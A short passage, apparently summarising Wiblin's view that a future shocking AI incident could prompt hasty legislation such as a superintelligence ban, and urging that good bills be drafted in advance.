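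Wiblin expects the politics to change suddenly after another shocking AI incident. Legislators who know little about AI would then want a simple response, and he guesses that informed groups would unite behind a ban on superintelligence. He urges people to draft good legislation beforehand. If Congress is in a hurry, it will probably work from whatever text exists. The moratorium bill is already written, while Amodei's proposed power to block training runs is only an outline.
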